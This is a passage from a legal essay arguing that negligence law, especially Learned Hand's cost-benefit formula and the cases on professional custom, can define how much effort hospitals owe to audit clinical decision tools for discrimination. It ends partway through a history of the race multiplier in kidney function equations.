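A hospital can know which kinds of discrimination the law prohibits without knowing how hard it has to look for them. Courts have long faced a similar problem in negligence law, which makes people who carelessly injure others pay for the injury. Courts have never required every possible precaution, and in 1947 a judge proposed a short formula for deciding which ones to require.

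An injured patient who sues for negligence must prove four elements. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that American states differ in how they state and apply them. The first is that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, as doctors and hospitals plainly do. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires in the circumstances. The third is that the breach caused the harm in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the fourth is that the patient suffered damage.

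Suppose a cardiologist trusts the heart failure score and sends home a patient who needed a specialist. The cardiologist owed the patient a duty of care, and breached it if a careful colleague would have doubted the score. But a negligence claim fails on causation if no specialist could have helped, and on damage if the patient recovers fully.

OCR does not need to prove all four elements of negligence to enforce section 92.210. The regulation creates the duty, and a hospital can violate it by making too little effort, even if no patient is harmed. So the useful part of negligence law here is the law of breach, which determines how much care is enough.

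### The barge in New York Harbor

Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, set out the formula in a dispute about a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges at a Manhattan pier. The lines soon gave way, and six barges drifted off, including the *Anna C*. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The man employed to look after the barge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the loss.

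Hand found no general rule about when a barge needs someone on board. The owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

The right-hand side is the expected harm, meaning the average loss over many similar occasions. It varies with place and time, since a barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. The burden includes more than money. Hand remarked that the barge must not become the bargee's prison. He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. He did not decide whether one was also required at night, because the custom of the harbour might determine that.

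Hand applied the test to one further precaution and counted only the harm it would have prevented. He thought that a bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored his protests. But the bargee would have noticed the leak and called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. An organisation that has already spent heavily on safety can still be careless if it omits a further measure that would have prevented more harm than it cost.

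### An invented example

Suppose a hospital uses a decision tool that has a 10% chance of having a discriminatory defect. The defect would cost patients $1,000,000 a year in missed and delayed treatment, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. An audit costs $60,000. Because this is less than the expected harm, the hospital owes its patients the audit.

A clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 patients. That is a fortieth of the hospital's patients, so the expected harm is also a fortieth, or $2,500, and the clinic does not owe a $60,000 audit. It does owe cheaper steps that are worth their cost. If querying the developer takes $200 of an employee's time and the answer has a fair chance of exposing the defect, the clinic should do it.

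A hundred such clinics together face an expected harm of $250,000, more than four times the cost of one audit. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $600. But a court applying Hand's formula to each clinic separately would find none at fault for failing to commission the audit. Unless the clinics have a way to share it, none has a duty to commission it, even though it is clearly worth doing.

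| | Patients a year | Expected harm a year | Cost of audit | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| One clinic | 1,000 | $2,500 | $60,000 | No |
| A hundred clinics together | 100,000 | $250,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

The example assumes that the audit always finds the defect and that the hospital can fix it for free. If the audit catches only half of such defects, it prevents $50,000 of expected harm, which is less than its $60,000 cost, so the hospital is not required to do it. The cost of repairs also counts as part of the burden. If a repair costs $200,000, the hospital should add $20,000, because there is a one-in-ten chance that it will need the repair. The total burden is then $80,000, still less than the $100,000 of expected harm. If a defect would otherwise go unnoticed for three years, one audit prevents three times as much harm.

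Because the test applies step by step, a cheap step can make an expensive one unnecessary. Suppose the hospital first asks the developer, whose test records would reveal half of all such defects. If the developer reports no defect, the chance of one falls from 10% to about 5% and the expected harm falls to about $53,000, so the hospital no longer has a duty to audit. If the developer refuses to answer, the chance stays at 10% or more and the duty remains. A hospital with an uncooperative developer must therefore do more of the checking itself or buy a different tool.

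Each of the clinic's patients faces the same expected harm as each of the hospital's, $2.50 a year. But the audit costs $1.50 per patient at the hospital and $60 per patient at the clinic, so Hand's formula requires it only at the hospital. A patient's legal protection therefore depends on how many other people use the same provider. The formula also has no term for wealth, so a rich private clinic with 1,000 patients owes no more than a poor one of the same size. OCR, by contrast, considers an entity's resources as well as its size.

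### What a hospital can foresee

Negligence law holds people responsible only for risks that a reasonable person would have anticipated. P in Hand's formula is therefore the probability of harm as a careful party would have judged it beforehand. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Andrew Selbst (2020) argued that AI strains this part of the law. Some AI does what people can already do, such as recognising a bus, so any onlooker can see when it fails. But medical decision tools often look for patterns that no doctor could find unaided, so a doctor cannot tell a surprising insight from a mistake. If more care would not have caught the error, the doctor was not negligent.

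Selbst imagined a hospital that misdiagnoses 10% of the patients it screens for cancer and uses AI to reduce the figure to 5%. However, the patients the AI misdiagnoses may be almost entirely different from those the doctors would have misdiagnosed, and they have nobody to sue.

This is a strong objection to blaming a doctor for a single diagnosis, but it has less force against a duty to audit. A hospital decides in advance whether to audit, with time to consider thousands of patients. It can foresee that a model trained mostly on men may be less accurate for women, even if it cannot foresee which woman the tool will misdiagnose. Hand similarly expected the barge's owner to foresee that people working in haste might moor barges badly, but not to foresee a tanker's propeller. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law about autonomous AI agents, also rejects the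 excuse that a harm was unforeseeable because its causal pathway was novel or obscure.

Foreseeability still limits the duty. A hospital with no warning from research, complaints or the tool's inputs has little reason to pay for an audit. Selbst doubted that such warnings would emerge quickly from experience, because developers keep failures secret, tools behave differently in different settings, and the technology changes fast.

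### The argument for reading the regulation this way

Nothing in 92.210 mentions negligence. The case for using negligence law to interpret it runs as follows:

1. The regulation requires "reasonable efforts" and does not define them.
2. When lawmakers leave a standard undefined, interpreters should begin with the meaning that courts have already given it.
3. Courts have worked out what precautions are reasonable against unintended harm most fully in negligence law.
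4. OCR's explanation relies on the same considerations as negligence law, namely risk, burden and what a party should have known.
5. In negligence law, a party owes a precaution when its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.
6. A covered entity must therefore audit a tool when the audit costs less than the discriminatory harm it can be expected to prevent.

*Morissette v. United States* (1952) supports the second premise. There, the Supreme Court presumed that when Congress borrows a term of art, it adopts the meaning courts have given it. But the established term in negligence is "reasonable care", and "reasonable efforts" has its own history. In *Suter v. Artist M.* (1992), the Court considered a law that required states to make reasonable efforts to keep children with their families. It held that the meaning would vary with the circumstances of each case, and did not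 use negligence law to define it.

Data security offers a closer parallel for the third premise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats unreasonably weak security as an unfair practice, and a federal appeals court traced its standard to the law of negligence, as Selbst recounts. Another appeals court held that the FTC's guidebook, past complaints and settlements had given companies fair notice of what was reasonable. So an agency can borrow the standard of reasonable care and spell out what it requires over time. But the court that traced the FTC's standard to negligence also threw out the agency's order against LabMD because the order was too vague to enforce.

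The fourth premise is mostly right. OCR weighed risk against burden, and its "should know" test is in effect a negligence test. OCR also said it did not intend to disrupt clinical decisions, expose patients to greater health risks or stop hospitals from using the tools entirely. But it never wrote that a hospital must take every step that is worth the burden.

The fifth premise is true of Hand's formula but overstates the formula's role in the law. Judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them a formula to apply. Hand's formula is one good account of what such a person weighs.

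Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion depends on which harms count as discriminatory. Unintended effects still count for disability but probably no longer count for race, so the same audit could be worth its cost as a check for disability discrimination but not for race discrimination.

### Careless discrimination

Legal scholars had applied negligence to discrimination long before OCR wrote 92.210. In *Negligent Discrimination*, David Oppenheimer (1993) argued that an employer can discriminate through carelessness. Under his theory, an employer has a duty to protect workers and applicants from discrimination, and breaches it by using a hiring practice when a less discriminatory one would serve its legitimate needs equally well. The employer is liable for discrimination that it knew or should have known about and could have prevented. Negligent discrimination therefore falls between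 disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact, which he and others compare to liability without fault.

Courts have accepted a version of this in one area of employment law. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court confirmed that an employer is liable for harassment by a victim's co-workers if it was negligent in controlling working conditions. Scholars want to go further. *The Invisible Ban* (2021) proposed a claim for "negligent disparate impact" that would let victims recover compensation, which ordinary disparate impact claims do not allow. Eisenstadt, in *Intent and Liability in Employment Discrimination*, described an emerging consensus among scholars that the legal concept of intent should include negligent discrimination.

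Andrés Páez's *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) applied Oppenheimer's theory to hiring algorithms. A rejected applicant can rarely prove how an opaque model produced a biased result, or that the employer should have foreseen it. Páez argued that the evidence against such models had made discrimination "foreseeable by default". The applicant would need to show only that the employer took no precautions, and the employer would then have to present evidence of its efforts to avoid bias. He wanted employers to keep reports on each model's purpose, data, performance, uses and the known failings of its earlier versions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, whose work Páez discusses, would go further and treat an employer's failure to audit as initial evidence of *intentional* discrimination.

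Oppenheimer had to argue that Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, contains a duty of care. Section 92.210(c) states one explicitly, so a hospital would find it harder to dispute that the duty exists. But the section does not shift the burden of proof as Páez proposed. Ajunwa's proposal would help most now that OCR looks for intent in race cases. Yet it conflicts with *Feeney*, which requires proof that an organisation acted because of the harm, and an organisation that never looked for a racial harm did not act because of it.

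### Purposes and prices

A negligence claim compensates one person for one injury, while a civil rights regulation is meant to secure equal access for whole groups. Selbst stressed that negligence law contains no duty to ensure that a tool's benefits are fairly distributed. This rules out importing all of negligence law into 92.210, but the law of breach can be useful on its own. The two fields are also less separate than this difference suggests. Ford's *Rethinking Rights After the Second Reconstruction* describes Title VII as a compromise between tort-like private enforcement and comprehensive regulation.

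In practice, courts work out what negligence law requires by deciding thousands of private lawsuits. But patients mostly cannot sue over unintended discrimination by a decision tool, so OCR would have to decide most of the cases itself.

A dollar figure for missed treatment cannot capture the wrong of discrimination. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues in *Indirect Discrimination* that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals. It can mark a group as inferior, deny people a basic good, or force them to be constantly aware of their race, and neutral policies can do this as seriously as openly discriminatory ones. A Black patient whose score included race points may therefore have a grievance even if she received the right care.

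However, Moreau does not reject negligence as a model. She traces the blame for most discrimination, direct or indirect, to negligence. In a 2018 lecture, described in Western Law's *Sophia Moreau Lectures on Discrimination and the Tort of Negligence* (2018), she called negligence the personal wrong most like discrimination, because both involve unreasonable behaviour towards another person's legitimate interests. This view does not require Hand's formula.

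This calculation can also reproduce discrimination. Selbst cites research by Martha Chamallas showing that courts that estimate lost earnings from tables based on race and sex award less to women and minority men. A hospital that valued harm by lost earnings would conclude that audits are worth least for the patients whom civil rights law protects. Hospitals should instead count a missed diagnosis equally for every patient.

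These objections justify limiting the formula to decisions about how hard to search and which remedies to try. The formula should not excuse discrimination that the hospital has already found. Under paragraph (a), a hospital cannot keep unlawful race points even if new software costs more than the harm.

### Unknown probabilities

The hospital in the example knew that the chance of a defect was 10%. A real hospital usually does not know the chance before an audit, but it only needs to judge whether the chance is above the break-even level. If an audit costs $60,000 and a defect could cause $1,000,000 in harm, that level is 6%. If published tests have found similar defects in one out of five comparable tools, the chance is probably far enough above 6% that the hospital hardly needs a more exact estimate.

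When even a rough estimate is impossible, the hospital can sort tools by how much damage they could do. Selbst reports that the law professor Nicholson Price would require no special testing of AI that recommends low-risk steps, such as extra monitoring, but would require some form of validation for AI that recommends powerful drugs. Sorting this way relies on a judgment about the size of the harm (L) instead of an unreliable guess about its probability (P). It needs adjusting for discrimination, because a tool that rations extra monitoring can seriously harm the patients it passes over.

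Liability can also discourage people from looking for defects. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan gave a qualified defence of negligence as the main source of liability for developers of general-purpose AI models. But he warned that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and he called for regulation to ensure they investigate. Hospitals have a similar reason not to look for defects in their AI tools. A duty to make reasonable efforts counters this only if OCR treats failure to look as a breach, even if no one later proves that the tool was defective.

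### When most patients gain

The hardest objection is that adding up costs and benefits lets gains for the majority outweigh harm to a minority. Another invented hospital has 36,000 patients with no disability and 4,000 disabled patients, all at risk of the same disease. Its doctors miss the disease in 5% of patients in each group, or 2,000 cases in total. A new tool misses it in 3% of the larger group and 8% of the smaller one, or 1,080 and 320 cases. The total falls by 600, but the hospital now misses the disease in 120 more disabled patients than before.

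In *Reasonable AI*, Mihailis Diamantis (2025) proposed calling an algorithm negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. This tool would pass because its overall error rate is 3.5%. The test is useful for deciding whether a product makes people safer overall, but it would be a poor reading of 92.210 because it gives the hospital no reason to look at disabled patients separately.

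Hand's formula gives a better answer when applied to one further step, keeping the old method for disabled patients and using the tool for everyone else. This would avoid the 120 extra missed cases and preserve the whole gain for the larger group. If running two methods costs less than the harm from those 120 cases, the hospital owes its disabled patients that step, and the majority's gains do not excuse omitting it. Disability law leaves room for such a split, but if the groups differed by race, the hospital would need a race-neutral repair, such as retraining the model on better data.

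Sometimes the only way to protect the smaller group is to withdraw the tool, and the majority's lost gains then count as part of the burden. In this example, withdrawal would prevent 120 missed cases among disabled patients but cause 720 among the others, so Hand's formula would favour keeping the tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2020) starts from a different idea of fairness, in which minority and majority patients should benefit equally, the AI should be equally accurate for both, and resources should go to all groups proportionately. The tool does not meet that standard, regardless of how many people it saves.

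Equal benefit is too strict a general requirement. Selbst's own example is a diagnostic tool that helps women slightly and men a great deal. Withdrawing it would harm both, and the better response is to look for an affordable way to improve it for women. But when a tool makes a protected group worse off than before, OCR should not let a hospital use the majority's gains to justify leaving that harm in place, because civil rights law exists partly to prevent majorities from benefiting by harming minorities. This would sometimes mean giving up a tool that saves more people than it harms, which Hand's formula would not require.

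## When common professional practice settles what is reasonable

In the barge case, Hand left open whether the owner needed a man aboard at night, because the custom of the harbour might settle it. Custom is what members of a trade or profession ordinarily do. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts treat it as evidence, and a jury may still conclude that the whole trade was careless. In medical malpractice cases, custom traditionally set the standard, so a doctor who did what other doctors did had met it. If hardly any hospital audits its decision tools, a court could find them all at fault under the ordinary rule, but the traditional medical rule would clear them all.

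### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, and each tug lost the last of its three barges. The owners of the coal sued the barges' owner, who sued the tugs.

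The weather bureau broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tows had stopped at the breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like it. But the only radios on the two tugs belonged to the masters, and neither worked.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' best defence for not having radios was that most companies did not supply them. Hand (1932) accepted that only one line did, but still held the tugs unseaworthy because a radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and could warn a crew of dangers it had no other way to learn about. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must make the final decision about what is required.

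Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. By his own account, the trade had no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and a court could side with the careful ones. The trial judge had even found that radio use was almost universal. So the decision is strong authority for holding a divided trade to the practice of its more careful members, but weaker authority for condemning a trade in which nobody takes the precaution. Later courts have adopted the broad version of Hand's rule anyway. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a record of the case's later history, lists 381 citations by 89 courts. In 2023, for example, a federal court in Wisconsin cited the case for the point that an industry's norms may not reflect reasonable prudence.

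### Why doctors set their own standard

At the start of the twentieth century, doctors faced the same rule as tug owners. According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, doctors' legal privileges grew with their social standing. Courts and scholars argued that doctors should set their own standard because jurors lack the training to call a widely used treatment careless, and because doctors, unlike tug owners, would put their patients' safety ahead of profit. Some courts have gone far in deferring to custom. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

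The rule always had exceptions, and *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession* (Peizer, 1975) described two. A jury could find a common practice negligent if medical experts testified that the practice was faulty, as they did in the case of a Louisiana radiologist who had not checked a patient's records. A jury could also find negligence without expert testimony when anyone could see the carelessness. For example, surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient could not avoid liability by proving that surgeons customarily rely on nurses to count the sponges.

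Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of a new restatement of this law, thinks both reasons have weakened. Doctors can take a decade to adopt a better practice even when nobody disputes that it is better. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Medicine has also become big business, and doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more of its services than doctors who do not. As for jurors, Peters cites studies in which doctors won about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers thought they should lose. Jurors this cautious about finding against doctors are unlikely to reject sound medical practice without good reason.

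By 2000, 21 American jurisdictions had either expressly rejected reliance on custom or endorsed a standard based on what a reasonable doctor would have done. Peters reports that most states' model jury instructions now use something like this standard, while Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, claim that all of them do. New Jersey's model instruction seems to contradict that claim, because it measures a doctor against the knowledge and skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025).

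### A test that eye doctors did not give

Barbara Helling first saw the ophthalmologists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959 for short-sightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she came back repeatedly with trouble that they attributed to the lenses. Carey did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968. She had glaucoma, in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, and she had lost nearly all her side vision. She was 32, and Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or longer.

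In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine eye pressure tests for patients under 40. About one person in 25,000 in that age group had glaucoma, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed, quoting *The T.J. Hooper*. The court held that reasonable prudence required the test whatever the profession did, because the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and the blindness it could prevent was permanent. It sent the case back only to settle the damages.

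Three of the nine justices agreed with the result but disliked the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He would have admitted that the court was imposing something close to strict liability, and justified it on the ground that a doctor who could have prevented the harm with a simple test, rather than an innocent patient, should bear the loss.

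*Helling* is the nearest precedent for a duty to test that goes beyond common practice, but the majority never weighed burden against risk as Hand had in the barge case. It considered only the price of one test and the harm to one patient. Utter mentioned that a high reading only leads to further tests, which confirm or rule out the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. Testing 25,000 patients under 40 would then find one case of glaucoma and send about 500 healthy people for more tests. The precaution might still be worthwhile, but the court did not do enough to show it. An audit seems easier to justify, because a hospital can check a tool once for all the patients it will assess, whereas the eye doctors would have had to test each patient separately.

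Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute meant to nullify *Helling*. It required a patient to prove that the doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer argued at the time that *Helling* would keep some significance, and the court that decided it agreed in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), reasoning that doctors can possess a skill they do not practise. Johnson (2026) recounts in *Beard v. The Everett Clinic, PLLC* that another Washington statute now refers to the care "expected of a reasonably prudent health care provider". So Washington did not return to judging doctors purely by custom. Few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*, and no reported New Jersey decision has cited it.

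### What the 2024 restatement changed

The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers. Its restatements organise judge-made law and sometimes push it in a new direction. Courts cite them often but do not have to follow them. In May 2024, as The ALI Adviser announced, the members approved the institute's first separate restatement of medical malpractice.

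Section 5 defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the state of medical knowledge at the time and the resources available in the practice setting. Customary practice is evidence of what doctors regard as competent, but it does not bind the jury. An official comment adds that common practice may fall short of what professionals themselves regard as competent, and that a doctor cannot then use as a defense that many others provide the same substandard care.

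The drafters argued over how much weight custom should keep. In an early draft, they wrote that custom "at least presumptively" establishes the standard. Peters expected doctors' lawyers to attack the project for abandoning custom, but the fiercest opposition came from patients' lawyers, who thought custom still counted for too much. In a January 2024 compromise, the drafters deleted the presumption but still described prevailing practices as "usually" competent.

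The restatement does not go nearly as far as *Helling*, which another of its comments calls "anomalous". In *Helling* the judges decided for themselves what eye doctors should do. Under section 5 the profession decides, and Barbara Helling would probably have lost, because no expert testified that competent colleagues would have tested her. But what professionals consider competent can differ from what they do. If hospital executives and specialists in medical data testified that a competent hospital checks its decision tools, a jury applying section 5 could find a hospital negligent even though most hospitals don't check theirs.

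It is uncertain how many courts will adopt section 5. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a JAMA article for doctors, warned that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now. According to The ALI Adviser, the US Supreme Court cited the restatement in both the majority and dissenting opinions in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. But that was a free-speech case about talk therapy and did not test the new standard.

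### Guidelines and minority opinion

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations from a medical body, such as advice to estimate kidney function without using race. Courts have usually treated guidelines as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If an expert accepts the guideline as reliable, a lawyer may still read passages aloud, but the jurors do not receive the document as an exhibit.

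Section 6 of the restatement gives guidelines a larger role, but only for the defence. A jury may, but need not, treat a doctor's compliance with an authoritative guideline as enough to show proper care. A patient cannot use a doctor's departure from a guideline in the same way to establish a breach. Stewart, who advised on the restatement, and Peck, who belonged to its consultative group, object that no court had adopted such a lopsided rule. They add that guidelines often conflict, citing a count of nearly 3,000 from more than 350 organisations, and that some exist partly to protect doctors from lawsuits. The rule does discourage doctors from treating guidelines as recipes, but that is a weak reason for letting only one side rely on them.

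Some guidelines have recommended formulas with race adjustments, so a doctor sued for malpractice could cite one to defend a race-adjusted result. OCR, by contrast, expects hospitals to learn from medical associations which tools may discriminate, so a guideline that warns against a formula can count against a hospital that keeps using it.

Under the long-standing respectable-minority rule, a doctor is not negligent merely for choosing a treatment that most colleagues would reject, provided that enough reputable practitioners support it. Pennsylvania's courts require support from a "considerable number." Washington juries hear a related instruction, which the state's supreme court upheld in *Beard* in March 2026. In that case, a lupus patient died after surgery for a perforated intestine, and doctors later found tuberculosis in her intestine. Her husband argued that her rheumatologist should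 have urgently referred her to an infectious disease specialist. The trial judge told jurors that a doctor is not liable for choosing one of several courses of treatment if the doctor used reasonable care and skill in making that choice, and they found for the rheumatologist.

These rules help a hospital that changes its practice before most others do. If it drops a race adjustment that most hospitals still use, it can point to the specialists who support the change. The rules help less if a hospital never considered an audit, because it was not following any school of thought. A hospital that compared an audit with a cheaper check and chose the check has a better argument, though a court would have to extend the rules from treatment decisions to management decisions.

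### The hospital's own duty

Malpractice law developed around individual doctors, but a hospital can also be negligent in its own right, which lawyers call corporate negligence. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (Illinois, 1965). An 18-year-old college footballer lost part of his leg after a doctor at the hospital set a fracture badly and the cast cut off his circulation. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital, whose staff had not watched the leg closely enough or called in a specialist. The court treated hospital custom and accreditation standards as useful but not conclusive evidence, as Hand had treated custom in the tug case.

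A later case, *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), is closer to an audit because it concerned equipment for detecting mistakes. During an operation in 1987, a misplaced breathing tube deprived a patient of oxygen and caused severe brain damage. A carbon dioxide monitor would have revealed the mistake, but the operating theatre didn't have one. Some other teaching hospitals already used these monitors, and the District of Columbia's highest court held that a jury could find the hospital negligent for not providing one. The decision supports judging a large hospital by what comparable hospitals have begun to do, even if the practice is not yet general.

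In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, Hall describes the limits that he and his fellow drafters set on an institution's duty in the restatement. An institution must take reasonable care in choosing and keeping its medical professionals, and in any medical decisions that it makes or actively reviews. The drafters did not require hospitals to supervise doctors' decisions as they happen, because they feared that managers would interfere with professional judgment. Hall wondered whether AI would push the law towards broader institutional liability, since it allows much closer real-time involvement in those decisions. A duty to audit does not depend on the answer, because a hospital can test a score without telling any doctor how to treat a patient.

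### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Jurors apply these standards in malpractice trials, and researchers have tested how AI affects their verdicts. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, a team led from Brown University asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had spotted the problem. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article from a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable:

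| Missed condition | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Far fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed that the AI had found fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often it wrongly cleared a scan, the share fell from half to a third, according to Medicine@Brown (2025).

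In a follow-up study published in Nature Health in March 2026, participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The researchers compared a single reading of the scan with a double reading, in which the radiologist looks at the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the sample as 282 people. Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both cases (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026; Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026).

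A 2021 experiment asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had chosen a harmful dose of a chemotherapy drug. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice, especially when the AI had recommended standard care, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, cautioned that real verdicts also depend on expert testimony and on how jurors influence one another.

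These experiments concerned individual doctors, and none covered whether a hospital should have tested its tool for discrimination. But they give hospitals a practical reason to audit. A hospital that knows how often a tool errs on its own patients can tell a jury, while one that has never checked must rely on the developer's figures. The information could also hurt the defense, since a doctor who overrode a tool with a very low error rate would presumably look worse to jurors.

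### When hardly anyone audits

Hospitals have a serious argument that low uptake excuses them. When thousands of organisations with different budgets and managers all decline the same precaution, it may well cost too much or achieve too little. An official who investigates a tool after it has harmed someone can easily see what an audit would have prevented and forget the cost of auditing all the hospital's harmless tools. The *Helling* court made a mistake of this kind when it ignored false alarms. An audit also requires more judgment than a radio or an eye-pressure test. The auditor has to choose the data, the groups to compare and the size of gap that matters, and two careful auditors could reach different conclusions about the same score. Until hospitals share a method, a hospital can fairly say that it did not know which audit OCR expected.

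On the other side, custom is good evidence of what a precaution is worth only when the people who set the custom also suffer if they get it wrong. A hospital that skips an audit saves money, while its patients are harmed by the missed referrals. Most patients do not know that the score exists, so they cannot choose a more careful hospital. Many hospitals may never have considered an audit, in which case their inaction is not evidence of its value either way. The traditional reasons for deferring to doctors are also weak here, because deciding whether to check a purchased product for errors is a management task, and hospitals and insurers have commercial reasons not to check.

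The regulation supports this second view. OCR added paragraphs (b) and (c) to change what hospitals do. If existing practice defined "reasonable efforts", nearly every hospital would have complied on the first day without doing anything new. OCR also did not include custom in its published factors, although it left the list open.

Whether common practice excuses a hospital should depend on which step it skipped. Reading a tool's list of inputs, asking the developer about it and entering the same patient twice with a different recorded race are all cheap, as the tugs' radios were, and a hospital should not be excused because others neglect these steps too. Low uptake should carry more weight as an excuse for skipping a full audit of patients' outcomes, particularly if hospitals can show that they considered one and rejected it for stated reasons. That excuse weakens as similar organisations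 start to audit. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a single company's practice helped to show that radios were practicable. A large hospital that knows its peers audit the same heart failure score, and has never asked what an audit would cost, is in much the same position as the tugs' owner. A clinic with six doctors is not in that position, at least until affordable audits are available to clinics of its size.

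## How doctors came to drop race from the kidney function equation

The race adjustment for kidney function went from common practice to hard to defend within a few years. *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues) reports that in early 2021 almost every clinical laboratory in the United States still gave one estimate of kidney function for African Americans and another for everyone else. That September, the two leading American kidney organisations told laboratories to report a single number, and OCR now uses the old equation as its standard example of a tool that needs mitigation. Several hospitals made the obvious repair of deleting the race term, but researchers who checked it against direct measurements found that it nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients.

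### What the equation estimates

The kidneys clean the blood by passing fluid out of it through many tiny filters. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the total volume of fluid these filters produce per minute. Doctors scale it to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres, so its unit is millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease.

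Doctors can measure GFR directly by injecting a tracer such as iothalamate and collecting timed samples of blood and urine, but this is too slow and expensive for routine care. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, and use it to calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR). Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter blood more slowly, but it also rises for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, including a muscular build, a high-protein diet and some drugs. The equations include other facts about the patient to correct for these.

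Doctors use the result to set drug doses, decide whether a scan with contrast dye is safe, and choose when to refer a patient to a specialist. The result also determines when a patient not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant. In the United States, this begins at a GFR of 20 or below. The average wait can be three to seven years, depending on where the patient lives.

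### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used formula, from 1976, was based on data from 249 men and had no race term. A national health survey from 1988–94 found that Black adults had higher creatinine on average than white adults, which raised the question of whether the same creatinine level indicated the same kidney function in both groups.

The equation that shaped practice for two decades came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets. Its investigators had measured glomerular filtration rate (GFR) directly in 1,628 patients with kidney disease. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) describes how they fitted the equation on 1,070 of those patients and tested it on the other 558. Patients recorded as Black had a measured GFR about 21% higher than other patients of the same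 age, sex and creatinine level. Because the investigators had fitted the logarithm of GFR, the equation applies this difference as a multiplier. The version in the National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* multiplies a Black patient's result by 1.212.

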